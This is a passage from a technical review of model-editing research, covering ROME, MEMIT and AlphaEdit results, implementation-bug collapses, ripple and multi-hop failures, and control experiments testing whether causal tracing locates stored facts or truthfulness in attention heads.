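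With 10,000 facts edited in GPT-J, MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalisation and 73.7% specificity. Specificity was 83.5% before editing. In GPT-NeoX the three scores were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on the same 10,000 facts reached 99.4% efficacy but made the model's text badly repetitive. For small numbers of edits, ROME generalised better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific.

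MEMIT shows that the middle MLP layers can hold a great many new associations, but it gives little evidence of how the model arranged the ones it already had. ROME can write a fact into one layer and MEMIT can spread a fact across six, and both edits work, so the arrangement of an inserted fact reflects the choice of editing method.

### Other architectures

To test whether the early site depends on details of GPT-style transformers, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for it in Mamba-2.8b, a recurrent model with no attention or separate MLP layers. Each of its blocks has three projection matrices. One feeds the recurrent part, which moves information between tokens, another feeds a gate, and the third writes the block's output to the residual stream.

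For tracing, they replaced the subject instead of adding noise, to avoid giving the model embeddings unlike any in its training. For example, they replaced "Michael Jordan" with "Pelé" in the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. Across 400 facts, Mamba had the same early and late sites as transformers. But in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size, the MLP outputs had a strong effect only at the early site, and no component of Mamba did.

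Sen Sharma and colleagues then applied ROME to each of the three matrices, using 2,000 CounterFact records. All three gave high overall scores across a range of early to middle layers. The output matrix worked best, scores for the gate matrix dropped suddenly at some layers, and edits to the recurrent path generalised poorly in early layers. So ROME needs a matrix whose input identifies the subject and whose output can still influence the answer, but that matrix doesn't have to be in an MLP layer.

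They speculated that reading text from left to right creates the early site. The end of a subject's name is the first point at which the model can recognise the subject, so it makes sense to look up facts there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* later complicated this explanation by tracing facts in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens and can use words on both sides. Both models had an early MLP site at the last subject token, though it was weaker and more diffuse than in comparable left-to-right models. Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model and may have inherited the pattern, but LLaDA was trained from scratch.

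The same study found that nearly all CounterFact answers are a single token long, so the dataset rarely tests whether an edit can produce a longer name. On another dataset, MEMIT's efficacy in LLaDA fell from 92% for one-token answers to 27% for four-token answers. In Llama 3 8B, a left-to-right model, it fell only from 98% to 89%.

### Tests on newer models

ROME's main scores remain high in more recent transformers. *STEAM* (2025) reports 100.0% efficacy, 99.0% generalisation and 85.9% specificity for single edits to Llama 3 8B, and 99.8%, 97.9% and 85.8% for Qwen2 7B.

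*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports worse results under a stricter test, which counts an edit as generalising only if the new answer is among the model's five most likely tokens. On CounterFact, ROME's generalisation by this test was about 39% to 47% in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-1.7B, although the models gave the new answer to the edited prompt about 99% of the time. The stricter test can't explain the whole difference from the 2022 results, because a model could not favour the new answer by an average of 62.7 points on paraphrases if that answer reached the top five less than half the time. The two studies' prompts or implementations probably differ as well.

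Tracing results are less uniform across model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In the GPT and Llama families, the early MLP layers generally had the largest effects, as in the original study. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, early attention layers had unusually large effects.

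Choe and colleagues' other tests gave mixed results. When they held the most important attention layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to their corrupted outputs, the tracing effect fell by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. But completely blocking attention outputs did impair recall, and they concluded that editors should target attention in these models. Yet ROME's MLP edits worked about as well in Qwen2 as in Llama 3. If attention does contribute most to recall in the Qwen family, an edit can succeed without changing it.

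The location also depends on whether the model receives the subject as text or as a picture. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every language model it tested. But in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, only the late site was active when the subject was a picture.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested whether one layer is enough by searching for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let the representation of Merkel pass through a chosen set of layers and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

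Across 2,000 CounterFact prompts per model, the necessary path averaged 5.9 steps in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3 8B, counting the embedding as a step. The paths often skipped layers. In about 80% of cases, the search also found a second, deeper path to the same answer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading".

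Their results are strong evidence against recall in a single step, but weaker evidence about where facts are stored, because a layer can be necessary for moving or reshaping information stored in other weights. It is also unclear whether the models use the second path when nobody intervenes.

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) shows how restoring several layers at once can mislead. Tracing in LLaDA-8B with windows of ten layers produced an early peak and a later one. When the layers were examined individually, no MLP layer accounted for more than about 3% of the lost probability, and the later peak was the sum of many small effects. Restoring attention in the first layer together with the next eight MLP layers recovered 94%. The MLP results for GPT-2 XL also come from windows of ten layers, so their peak in the middle of the network identifies a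 region rather than a single layer.

### The missing control

The 2022 experiments showed that the unedited GPT-2 XL carries information about a subject through its middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. They also showed that changing one matrix there can attach a new answer to that subject without attaching it to most related subjects. Neither these results nor the comparisons with other editing methods show whether the same matrix held the old answer.

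One reason is that those comparisons change both the method and the layer. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits layer 18, while the fine-tuning baseline edits layer 1 and constrained fine-tuning edits layer 0. Meng and colleagues chose the baselines' layers in a trial on 50 records, which is a fair way to find the best layer for each. But because the layers differ, ROME's advantage could come from its protection of other keys, its location, or both.

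The sweep over layers and tokens avoids this problem, but its result has another explanation. In the first layers, the model may not yet have combined "Space" and "Needle" into a recognisable landmark, so an edit has no reliable key. In the last layers, a new value arrives too late for attention to copy it. Edits would therefore work best in the middle layers, even if the model stored its facts somewhere else. If this explanation is right, the sweep should show a similar peak for invented landmarks, which the model has never learned anything about.

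Both explanations predict that averages over many facts will peak in the middle layers, so those averages can't distinguish them. Comparing individual facts could, because their traces peak at different layers, but Meng and colleagues did not check whether each edit worked best at the layer where tracing had located the fact.

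## What edited models get wrong

Meng and colleagues' benchmark checks whether an edited model gives the new answer, keeps giving it when the wording changes, and still gives the same answers about similar subjects. Later researchers ran harder tests and found very different kinds of failure. Some come from a mistake in ROME's released code, and others depend on how researchers score an edit. Neither kind has much to do with where a model stores its facts. Failures are more relevant to that question when the code works and the model states the new fact but gets its consequences wrong.

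### Collapse after a single edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model stopped producing coherent text. They then applied each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of each of three models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns lower probability to real text, on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. Of the 21,919 edits, 77 collapsed GPT-2 XL, 85 collapsed GPT-J and 21 collapsed Llama 2 7B. The worst edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 68 to about 180,000 and reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 45% to zero.

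Fewer than one edit in 250 caused a collapse, so average scores barely changed. The standard check for side effects could miss a collapse even when applied to a single edit. When Yang and colleagues changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL's perplexity rose above 6,000, but the model still scored perfectly on keeping unrelated answers unchanged. Most of the harmful edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J involved a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada".

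Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, and Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, independently traced the problem to ROME's code. The formula needs one key, k∗, an average over prompts with random text in front of the subject. The code used k∗ in some places and, in others, a key k° from the prompt with nothing in front:

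Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wk°)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk°)

In the correct formula, the denominator is (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗, a kind of squared length, so it is always positive. If the two keys in the product differ, it isn't guaranteed to be positive and can be close to zero. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for edits that caused collapse, while the numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

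The faulty edit still hits its target. For the input k°, the denominator cancels and the matrix returns exactly v∗, so the model gives the new answer. For any other input x, the matrix adds the gap v∗ − Wk° multiplied by

(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk°)

Suppose "Minecraft" appears mid-sentence, with a key close to k∗. If the numerator of this fraction is about 9.6, as in an ordinary edit, the matrix adds 240 times the gap. Even a key that barely resembles k∗ can receive several times the gap, which would explain why text on other topics also becomes incoherent.

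The two keys differ so much in these cases because in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J the first token of an input, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, has very different activations from later tokens. If a one-token subject opens the prompt, k° is a first-token key and k∗ is not. Llama and Mistral models mostly avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special token at the start of every input. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models collapsed as well. The subjects in Llama 2's 21 cases end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and nobody has explained why that matters.

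Using k∗ throughout prevents the collapse. Across GPT-2 XL's problem cases, the highest perplexity after editing fell from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 before editing. But the corrected edit had an efficacy of only 5% on those cases, because the test prompts begin with the subject and so produce the first-token key, which the edit hardly affects. Putting random text before the test prompts raised efficacy to 100% but raised generalisation only to 17%.

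Collapse is therefore evidence of a flaw in an implementation and doesn't count against the idea that the edited layer stores facts. The repair does complicate that idea, though. GPT-2 XL computes a very different key for "Minecraft" at the start of a text than it does later on, so even a single word can need two entries.

### Forgetting over many edits

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied up to 1,000 successive ROME edits to the same model. Nearly all edits succeeded until the model suddenly broke down, after about 100 edits in some runs and nearer 1,000 in others. It then lost its earlier edits, no longer accepted new ones reliably and failed at ordinary language tasks. A single "disabling edit" caused each breakdown, and the same edit ruined the model even when applied first. The researchers called this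 a fundamental limitation of ROME. *Rebuilding ROME*, which shares two of its three authors with that study, overturned this conclusion by showing that a corrected implementation of ROME no longer produced such breakdowns.

The earlier study also found a slower decline before the breakdown. Specificity fell steadily, and the model lost some earlier edits even though no two edits shared a subject. The correction did not prevent this decline. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, *Rebuilding ROME* reports 97.9% efficacy and 96.2% generalisation with the corrected code, compared with 62.4% and 59.1% with the original. But specificity with the corrected code was only 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model.

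Slow forgetting is expected from the algebra. An edit's share s(x) for another subject's key is seldom exactly zero, so each edit shifts other outputs slightly, and thousands of small shifts add up. Any linear memory with overlapping keys has this problem, so slow forgetting is compatible with the lookup-table view of the layer.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to remove the interference altogether. The method starts with a sample of keys, K₀, whose outputs should stay the same. It finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component and builds a matrix P that keeps only the part of a vector lying in those directions. These directions form the null space of K₀ᵀ, meaning that K₀ᵀ maps them to zero. If an editor multiplies the update Δ by P, then for every protected key k

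(W + ΔP)k = Wk + ΔPk = Wk

because Pk is zero. ROME's C⁻¹ steers an edit towards directions in which ordinary keys vary little, while AlphaEdit confines the edit to them. The edit then acts only through whatever part of the new subject's key lies there.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, they measured 99.3% efficacy and 93.4% generalisation, close to the published results, but specificity fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. AlphaEdit's proof doesn't rule out this drop, because it covers only a fixed sample of keys and treats very small components as zero. Performance stayed stable up to about 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage over older methods was inconsistent on newer model families, and large numbers of edits weakened the models' general abilities and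 refusal behaviour.

### Scoring what the model actually writes

Many editing studies score answers by teacher forcing. If the new answer has several tokens, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one, and it stops at the length of the correct answer. A model that gets the first token wrong can therefore still get later ones right, and the test doesn't show what the model would have written afterwards.

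In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets and edited each model to correct the answers it had got wrong. Across six editing methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, the average success rate was 38.5% under realistic conditions and roughly 96% under conventional scoring. ROME, with the key error corrected, reached 58.5% under realistic conditions.

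They then changed the scoring one step at a time, using 3,000 of the questions and Llama 3 8B. For ROME, the success rates in percent were as follows, with each row keeping the changes above it:

| Scoring | Question alone | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 98.5 | 93.0 |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 96.7 | 85.1 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 95.4 | 78.3 |
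| The model writes until it stops | 47.8 | 55.6 |

Most of the drop comes from letting the model finish its output. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Others went on to make irrelevant or false statements. These are faults in an editing tool, but they aren't evidence that the edit was made in the wrong place, because the model had already given the right answer. The edit may not be responsible for all of the drop, since Llama 3 8B is a base model, not trained as a chat assistant, and such models often ramble after answering a question.

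Repeated editing gave far worse results. After 1,000 successive ROME edits, success under realistic evaluation was about 0.1% in each of the three models tested. Even with teacher forcing, it was only 3% to 11%. This is hard to reconcile with the 97.9% that *Rebuilding ROME* reports after 5,000 edits to GPT-J. CounterFact's lenient two-answer comparison can't explain the difference, because in GPT-J the new answer's probability still exceeded the old one's by an average of 72 percentage points. The studies used different models and data, and the corrected method may be much less stable in some models than in others.

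Researchers still score edits in different ways. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure, while *KLOD* (2026) uses teacher forcing. A low specificity score can also reflect what the model didn't know before the edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that only about 33% of the specificity questions sampled from zsRE had reference answers that matched Llama 3 8B Instruct's output before any edit.

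### Leakage into other answers

CounterFact tests specificity with prompts that don't mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that mentioning the subject can change the answer to an unrelated question. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of words related to Rome, such as "Vatican".

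The test for this effect puts the edited statement in front of CounterFact's usual specificity prompts. In one case, the statement that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes before a question about Montesquieu's native language, which the model should still answer with French. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model rated the correct answer as more likely than the edited one.

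| Model and editor | Usual prompt | Edited statement in front |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

When the edited statement is put in front of the prompt, the unedited models also do worse, probably because they tend to repeat a word they have just read. But ROME's score in GPT-2 XL falls by 62 points, compared with 26 for the unedited model. ROME looks better than constrained fine-tuning on the usual prompts but worse on these.

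This leak can occur even when the edited matrix behaves exactly as the formula specifies. Montesquieu's key may have a share s(x) near zero, so that the edit adds almost nothing at his name. But the edit does add v∗ at "Darrieux", and attention in later layers can read from that position whatever the next question is. The leak suggests that v∗ pushes the model towards "English" in a wider range of contexts than it would if it encoded only one person's mother tongue.

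An edit can also damage the subject's other facts, which CounterFact's main scores don't measure. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested for this damage using only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and the test checks whether the model still names Prince's mother correctly. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the model still answered only 37.6% of such questions correctly. The edit adds v∗ whichever fact the prompt asks about, and the penalty in ROME's search for v∗ evidently does little to protect the subject's other properties.

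### Consequences that do not follow

Cohen and colleagues designed their benchmark, RippleEdits, mainly to test what a new fact implies. For example, if Carminowe is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Carminowe's sibling. GPT-2 XL edited with ROME got 26.5% of such logical consequences right. It scored 37.9% on questions that combined the new fact with another fact about the new sibling, such as his profession, and 37.7% on questions that described Prince instead of naming him, for example as the founder of Paisley Park Records.

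Edited models made far fewer errors when the prompt used another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" instead of "Prince". Accuracy in giving the new fact was at least 86.8% for every model and method. Many aliases, unlike descriptions, contain part of the familiar name, so they may produce a similar key.

Changing the form of the sentence can affect an edited model's answer more than changing the name. In their study of forgetting, Gupta and colleagues edited facts as questions and then tested them as unfinished sentences. About 70% of the successful edits failed to carry over to the new form. After an edit that set Martha Neumark's date of birth to 1904, GPT-2 XL answered the question correctly but completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

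*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tested longer chains of facts. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model is then asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The correct answer changes from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. After ROME edits, GPT-J could state every separate fact in 84.6% of the chains, but it answered only 7.4% of the multi-step questions correctly, down from 40.5% before editing.

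Accuracy rose to 19.9% when the researchers prompted the model to write out its reasoning. This makes sense if the edit depends on the subject's name. Once the model has written "University of Glasgow", the name produces the key that triggers the second edit. If the model works out the employer internally, the name may never appear at a position where it can trigger the edit. But if this explanation were right, RippleEdits scores should have been lower for questions that describe the subject than for questions that name it, and the two scores were almost identical.

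These failures are evidence against the idea that one entry in one MLP layer is a single record of a fact, which the model uses whenever that fact is relevant. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the layer stores an association between a name and an answer.

### Are the consequences separate entries?

A defender of localised storage can reply that the unedited model may store a fact's consequences as separate entries, which the edit didn't change. MQuAKE offers some support for this. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which the unedited GPT-J could recall every fact, yet it answered fewer than half of the multi-step questions. So it can't have been combining those facts reliably, and it may have memorised some of the answers it got right.

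The reply is most convincing for reversed statements. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) made edits such as changing the country whose capital is Paris from France to England, then asked the model for the capital of England. With AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B recalled 98.45% of the new facts in the direction of the edit and 0.88% in reverse. The question contains "England" but not "Paris", so the model never produces the key for Paris. Guo and colleagues point out that methods since ROME have refined the update but still process the subject first and predict the answer that follows it.

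Ordinary training also fails to teach a model the reverse of a fact. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Berglund and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on statements of the form "A is B" did not learn "B is A". If training leaves the two directions separate, an edit that changes only one of them may reflect how the model stores the fact.

The idea that facts are stored as separate entries explains the other consequences less well, because an untouched entry should still give the old answer. When Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in GPT-2 XL, the model gave the old answer in only 27%. In 31% it gave a non-answer such as "a mystery", and in 42% it gave another wrong answer. For LLaMA 7B, the old answer accounted for 20.5% of failures. So when these edits failed, they usually changed the answer, but not to the right one.

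That disturbance could mean the answer normally depends on the edited entry. It could also be a side effect of adding v∗ wherever the subject's name appears, including in questions the model answers from another entry. We can't tell which from the model's output alone. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) similarly argues that tests of output cannot verify whether new knowledge has replaced the old inside the model.

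The models could work out many consequences of a new fact from the prompt that they missed when the fact was written into their weights, so a general inability to draw consequences isn't enough to explain the failures either. Cohen and colleagues also tested unedited models with the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". Averaged over the benchmark, LLaMA 7B scored 29 points higher this way than after a ROME edit. In Xu and colleagues' reversal tests, a method that supplies the fact in the prompt reached 51.78% on Llama 3 8B.

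Whether editing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it depends partly on how the model organised its knowledge before the edit. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a dataset of relations between entities. Some of the models developed a bilinear structure, in which, roughly, a matrix for each relation links the vectors of the two entities. Editing a fact in those models also changed its reverse and the facts that depended on it, whereas edits to models without the structure did not spread.

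## Editing in places where the fact or behaviour was not located

An edited model's answers can show that the edit introduced a new fact, but not whether it was made where the old fact was stored. To test this more directly with control edits, a researcher locates the fact by some other method, then makes the same kind of edit there and elsewhere. If success at the located place is evidence that the fact was stored there, edits elsewhere should work less well.

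How much worse they do determines how strong the evidence is. A successful edit multiplies the odds that a layer holds the fact by this ratio:

P(success if the layer holds the fact) / P(success if it does not)

If edits always succeed in the layer that holds the fact and succeed half the time in other layers, the likelihood ratio is 2, so a successful edit raises the odds that the edited layer holds the fact from 1:1 to 2:1. If edits nearly always succeed in other layers too, the ratio is close to 1 and a success is almost no evidence that the edited layer holds the fact.

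### 652 facts in GPT-J

Hase and colleagues ran this control on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, using 652 CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly. They took two measurements for each fact at nine layers. The first was the tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers. The second was the rewrite score of a ROME edit at that layer:

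(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises p for "Paris" from 2% to 93%, the score is 0.91/0.98, or about 93%.

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. If we treat these scores as rough success rates, the ratio above is at most about 1/0.96, or 1.04, for any of those layers. A ratio of 1.04 would move even odds to about 51 to 49. Tracing placed many of the facts well away from layer 6, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 almost always worked.

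At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was weakly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If tracing identified the best place to edit, the correlation should be positive.

Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. They repeated this for generalisation, specificity and the average of all three scores. The table gives the percentage of variance explained for ROME.

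| Predictor | Rewrite score | Generalisation | Specificity | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 94.7 | 27.9 | 1.1 | 62.0 |
| Tracing effect | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both | 94.8 | 30.3 | 1.5 | 62.9 |

The choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and tracing adds only 0.1 percentage points. Every layer except the last had an average rewrite score above 96%, so most of the variation must come from the last layer's failures. The 94.7% therefore doesn't show that the choice among the other eight layers matters much. It also leaves very little variation for tracing to explain.

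Tracing also adds little to predictions of the scores in the remaining columns, which answers much of the possible objection that the rewrite score is too easy and ignores damage to other facts. It adds only 2.4 points for generalisation, where far more of the variation is unexplained, and less than half a point for specificity. For the average of the three scores, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers, so even the small gain in prediction doesn't support editing at the layers tracing identifies.

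The result also held with zsRE questions, GPT-2 XL, wider tracing windows, and tracing effects measured only at the last subject token. It held when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They also considered whether most facts might be so spread out that any edit would change part of them. For the 74 facts whose large tracing effects were confined to a few layers, tracing added 0.2 points.

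The best layer to edit also depends on what the score measures. To check whether an edit damaged the subject's other properties, Hase and colleagues generated descriptions of each subject with the unedited model and measured how improbable they were under the edited model. Edits to later layers generally did better on this test, although earlier layers were mostly better on the other scores.

### Making the edit resemble the tracing

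Causal tracing and ROME involve different tasks. Tracing adds noise to the subject, then restores a hidden state, which helps the model give the true answer. A ROME edit leaves the subject clean and changes the weights so that the model gives a false answer. Perhaps their results would agree if the tasks were more alike.

Hase and colleagues tried four variants of the editing task:

- **Tracing reversal** makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
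- **Fact erasure** lowers the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact amplification** raises the probability of the true answer.
- **Fact forcing** trains the model to give the true answer even though the subject is noisy.

Tracing improved the prediction of erasure scores by at most 0.3 points, even though erasure might seem the most likely to benefit, since knowing where a fact is should make it easier to remove. For reversal and amplification, the improvement was at most 1.5 points.

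The link between tracing effects and rewrite scores was clearest for fact forcing. For fine-tuning five adjacent layers, the choice of layer alone explained 63.4% of the variance in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. The gain was 2.7 points for fine-tuning a single layer and only 0.3 points for ROME.

The noisy input seems to account for the gain, because the variants that changed only the target answer, or raised its probability instead of lowering it, produced no comparable gain. Tracing therefore does predict where a weight change can best repair the damage done by noise, but that is a different task from replacing a fact when the subject is clear. Even for fact forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would work better than following the tracing results.

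### Averages and individual facts

In Meng and colleagues' sweep, edits worked best, on average, at depths where tracing effects were also large. Hase and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because average editing success and average tracing effects can peak at similar depths even if a fact traced to layer 17 is no easier to edit at layer 17 than a fact traced to layer 5.

Even average tracing effects don't always match editing success across layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared them with MEMIT's efficacy at different positions of a four-layer editing window in each model. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA. In Dream, tracing effects declined after the early-to-middle layers, but efficacy did not follow the same pattern.

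Research on models that also process sound or images offers more support for tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), edits were generally better and more specific at the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. For text, edits at the last word of the subject did better than edits at the first. These results are again averages, so they can help in choosing where to edit but don't show where an individual fact is stored.

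*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much choosing layers by tracing improves edits to Gemma 3. Edits to the last three layers, the default location, succeeded nearly as often as edits to the traced layers (94.77% compared with 95.22%). The choice of layer had a larger effect on fine-grained generalisation, where the scores were 70.90% and 75.01%, but the last three layers did slightly better on fine-grained specificity. Choosing layers separately for each input raised fine-grained generalisation to 76.25%, although ordinary generalisation fell from 93.33% to 91.09%.

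Meng and colleagues could also reply that the middle MLP layers are interchangeable, as they conjectured. But in GPT-J, rewrite scores stayed high from layer 1 to layer 25, a much wider range than the middle layers. The conjecture also allows that MLP layers store facts, but if it is true, a successful edit can't show which layer stores a given fact.

Hase and colleagues also suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that some happen to do so. They found this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving suitable input from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues of BERT, an earlier transformer, for the finding that changing the order of layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite the same study for the finding that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both findings could be true if swapping neighbouring layers does little harm and swapping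 distant ones does a lot.

The choice of token is better supported than the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped reveal the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average, but they note that nobody had yet tested this link for individual facts.

### What if tracing is a poor locator?

The lack of correlation between measured location and edit success would be less surprising if causal tracing often located facts incorrectly, because such errors weaken the correlation even if location matters a great deal.

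Tracing may not reliably identify the single layer where a fact is stored. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts. The answer "Paris" appeared to come from layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find ... in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". A single stored record should stay in the same layer when the wording changes, but the model could be using different records for different prompts.

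*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream from those that later extract it to produce an answer. Tracing selected a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, which the paper argues makes edits less robust. If so, a better localisation method might restore the link between localisation and editing.

Researchers can test this by putting information in known places. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of groups of invented people. Training on each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied methods meant to make the models forget some of those details, and scored how well the resulting weight changes identified the weights that held the details, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect.

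SimNPO, a training method that can change weights throughout the model, suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the location of the target weights. But SimNPO's localisation score was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the other method. An edit can therefore stop a model from giving an answer without targeting the weights that held it.

When Boglioni and colleagues tried to bring the details back by fine-tuning the models on other people's data, the models edited with the informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the informed method did. The email result is some evidence that changing the right weights makes forgetting last longer, but the informed method also used a different training objective, so location may not explain the whole difference.

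Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps an editor choose where to intervene. They put invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B either through the model's own weights or through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices beside the existing ones. Their method for locating the facts scored 0.981 on the same scale from chance to perfect. But the place that held the fact was the better place to remove it in only 17 of 36 cases, because intervening through LoRA worked better in 35 of them, wherever the fact was stored.

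Inaccurate localisation therefore can't fully explain why edits work in other places. The best place to change an answer can differ from where the information is stored, even when that location is known. However, these experiments involved artificial facts and forgetting, whereas ROME inserts new facts.

### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Facts are a difficult case because a model may store each one more than once. Wang and Veitch ran a similar control on a behaviour, truthfulness, in Alpaca-7B. This model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and each head computes its attention weights separately.

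They started from inference-time intervention, a method Li and colleagues developed to make models more truthful. It trains a simple classifier, or probe, on each attention head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a vector to each one's output. The vector is the difference between the head's average outputs on truthful and false answers, scaled to a chosen strength.

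Wang and Veitch compared these 16 heads with 16 sets of randomly chosen heads on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They multiplied scores for truthfulness and informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by declining to answer. Steering at the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This result alone would look like strong evidence that the 16 selected heads encode truthfulness.

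But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the steering vectors. A head with an inaccurate probe may also give a noisy vector, so steering the random heads may have failed because their vectors were poor, even if the heads were usable.

To give every location a fair chance, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each one. They trained rank-one changes to the attention output matrices on pairs of truthful and false answers, raising the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one. Their edit changes the residual stream r after a layer's attention to

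r + (aᵀo) × (the sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)

Here o contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and W_h is the part of the output matrix that head h writes through. Training finds the vectors a and b_h. The number aᵀo sets the strength of the edit for each input, and the b_h vectors set its direction.

Optimised edits at the 16 selected heads did about as well as optimised edits at all 1,024, the benchmark for tuning the whole model. Optimised edits at the random heads were often just as effective, although simple steering at those same heads had worked badly.

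Editing 16 heads together may allow enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the result of tuning the whole model, although probes on those five heads were all inaccurate. This suggests that about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, though a sample of 24 gives only a rough estimate.

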